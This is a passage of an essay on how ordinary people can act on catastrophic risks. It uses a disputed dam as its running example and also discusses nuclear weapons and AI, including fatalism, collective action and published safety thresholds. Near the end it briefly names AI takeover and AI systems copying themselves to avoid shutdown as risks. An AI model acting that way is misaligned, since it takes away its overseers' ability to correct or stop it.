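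But her own efforts are up to her. Cicero, explaining the Stoic view, compares a person to an archer who does everything he can to shoot straight, although he can't control whether the arrow hits the target. Similarly, the resident could write a careful letter to the council and then sleep well, whatever it decides. So Stoic advice doesn't excuse her from writing the letter.

This seems to be the right way to treat fear. Once the resident has read the reports, bought insurance and written her letter, lying awake adds nothing. Until then, some worry may be useful if it gets her to do these things. Stein had less reason for her calm. She argued that either the bomb would leave nobody alive to be interested in it, or it would be just another weapon. But people have to take precautions beforehand, while they are still alive to be interested.

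### Private resignation and public neglect

Suppose 2,000 residents are worried about a dam, and the council will order an inspection if 500 of them write to ask for one. They could easily get it, but each of them thinks nobody else will write, and so doesn't write either. The council receives no letters and concludes that nobody is worried. Each resident was right that one letter wouldn't have been enough, but the dam goes uninspected because none of them wrote.

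Arrowsmith Press' *The Sky Did Not Burn* makes this complaint about both the atomic bomb and AI. People at the time reasoned that the bomb was coming regardless and that they should therefore be the ones to build it, and the essay hears the same reasoning in talk about AI today. Calling a technology inevitable, it warns, can become "a self-fulfilling surrender". Cowen's claim that AI is coming anyway has this weakness. It is partly a prediction about what people will do, and some of them will do less to prevent it if they believe the prediction. (That doesn't make it false. If enough companies and governments are determined to go ahead, AI will come whether or not anyone else surrenders.)

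Peter Sandman, who has spent more than 40 years advising companies and public agencies on how to talk about risk, thinks people do so little about possible mass extinctions partly because they feel powerless and, in his words, "fatalism and paralysis set in". Drivers can easily list ways to protect themselves from car crashes, such as slowing down or wearing a seat belt, but few people have a comparable list for nuclear war or an AI takeover. Some believe that nothing would help, others that governments will never take the steps that would, and others that their own contribution is worthless.

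He thinks some people calmly decide not to worry about a problem they consider unsolvable, much as Downs's voters decide not to study politics. Others are so frightened that they can't bear to think about it, like women who don't check for lumps because they are terrified of breast cancer. Both groups may look indifferent. He says that insisting on how serious the danger is won't help with either group, and may make matters worse with the frightened people.

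*The difficult psychology of existential risk*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause AI development, gives a similar account. The group compares first taking the danger seriously to receiving a cancer diagnosis, because people feel that the problem is too big and they are too small. It tells them that they can write letters, protest, donate money or join a group, and that these actions have a real impact.

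This is fairly weak evidence. Sandman is relying on professional experience, and PauseAI is recruiting members. Neither measures whether people who feel powerless do less because of that feeling. The causation might also run the other way, since someone who doesn't want to give up an evening has a reason to decide that doing so would achieve nothing. Sandman notes that people who dislike the proposed remedies for climate change are motivated to think the risk is small. They could just as easily be motivated to think the remedies are useless.

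### What a layperson can do without judging the science

PauseAI's suggestions are for people who already agree that AI development should stop. The resident hasn't decided which panel is right, but she can still do several things that make sense either way.

She can ask the council to pay for an inspection by engineers who have no stake in the dam. If Panel One is right, they may find the fault in time, and if Panel Two is right, the town can stop arguing about it. She doesn't need to be able to recognize a dangerous crack herself. She only needs to know that the inspectors can and that nobody will punish them for reporting one.

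She can also ask the owner to publish thresholds in advance. The owner might promise to warn the town if more than five litres a second leak through the base, and to lower the water if the leak passes ten. An engineer has to choose the thresholds, but anyone can compare them with a published measurement. Without thresholds, the owner could decide after each bad reading that it wasn't bad enough. Thresholds also protect the owner from people who would treat every minor leak as an emergency.

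Voting and writing to representatives take little effort, and Parfit's calculation gives her a reason to do both even though her vote or letter will probably never decide an outcome. If she can't judge the candidates' views on dams, she can still prefer one who would publish the inspection reports.

Some preparations help whatever the probability of a disaster. She can learn the way to high ground, sign up for flood warnings and keep copies of important documents somewhere else. These steps protect her from a flood, but nobody can prepare at home for human extinction. Many disasters would fall short of extinction, though, and a household with some food and water would cope better with several of them.

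Finally, she can decide now when to think about the dam again. If she can move for $20,000, she should do so if she thinks Panel One has more than about a 40% chance of being right. So she can ask the engineers which results would favour Panel Two enough to bring her below 40%, and when they expect to have them. If they plan to drill into the clay core in March, she can put that in her calendar and stop reading about dams until then. People who are unsure about AI could do the same with events that forecasters have already named, such as an independent finding that AI systems can copy themselves and avoid being shut down.
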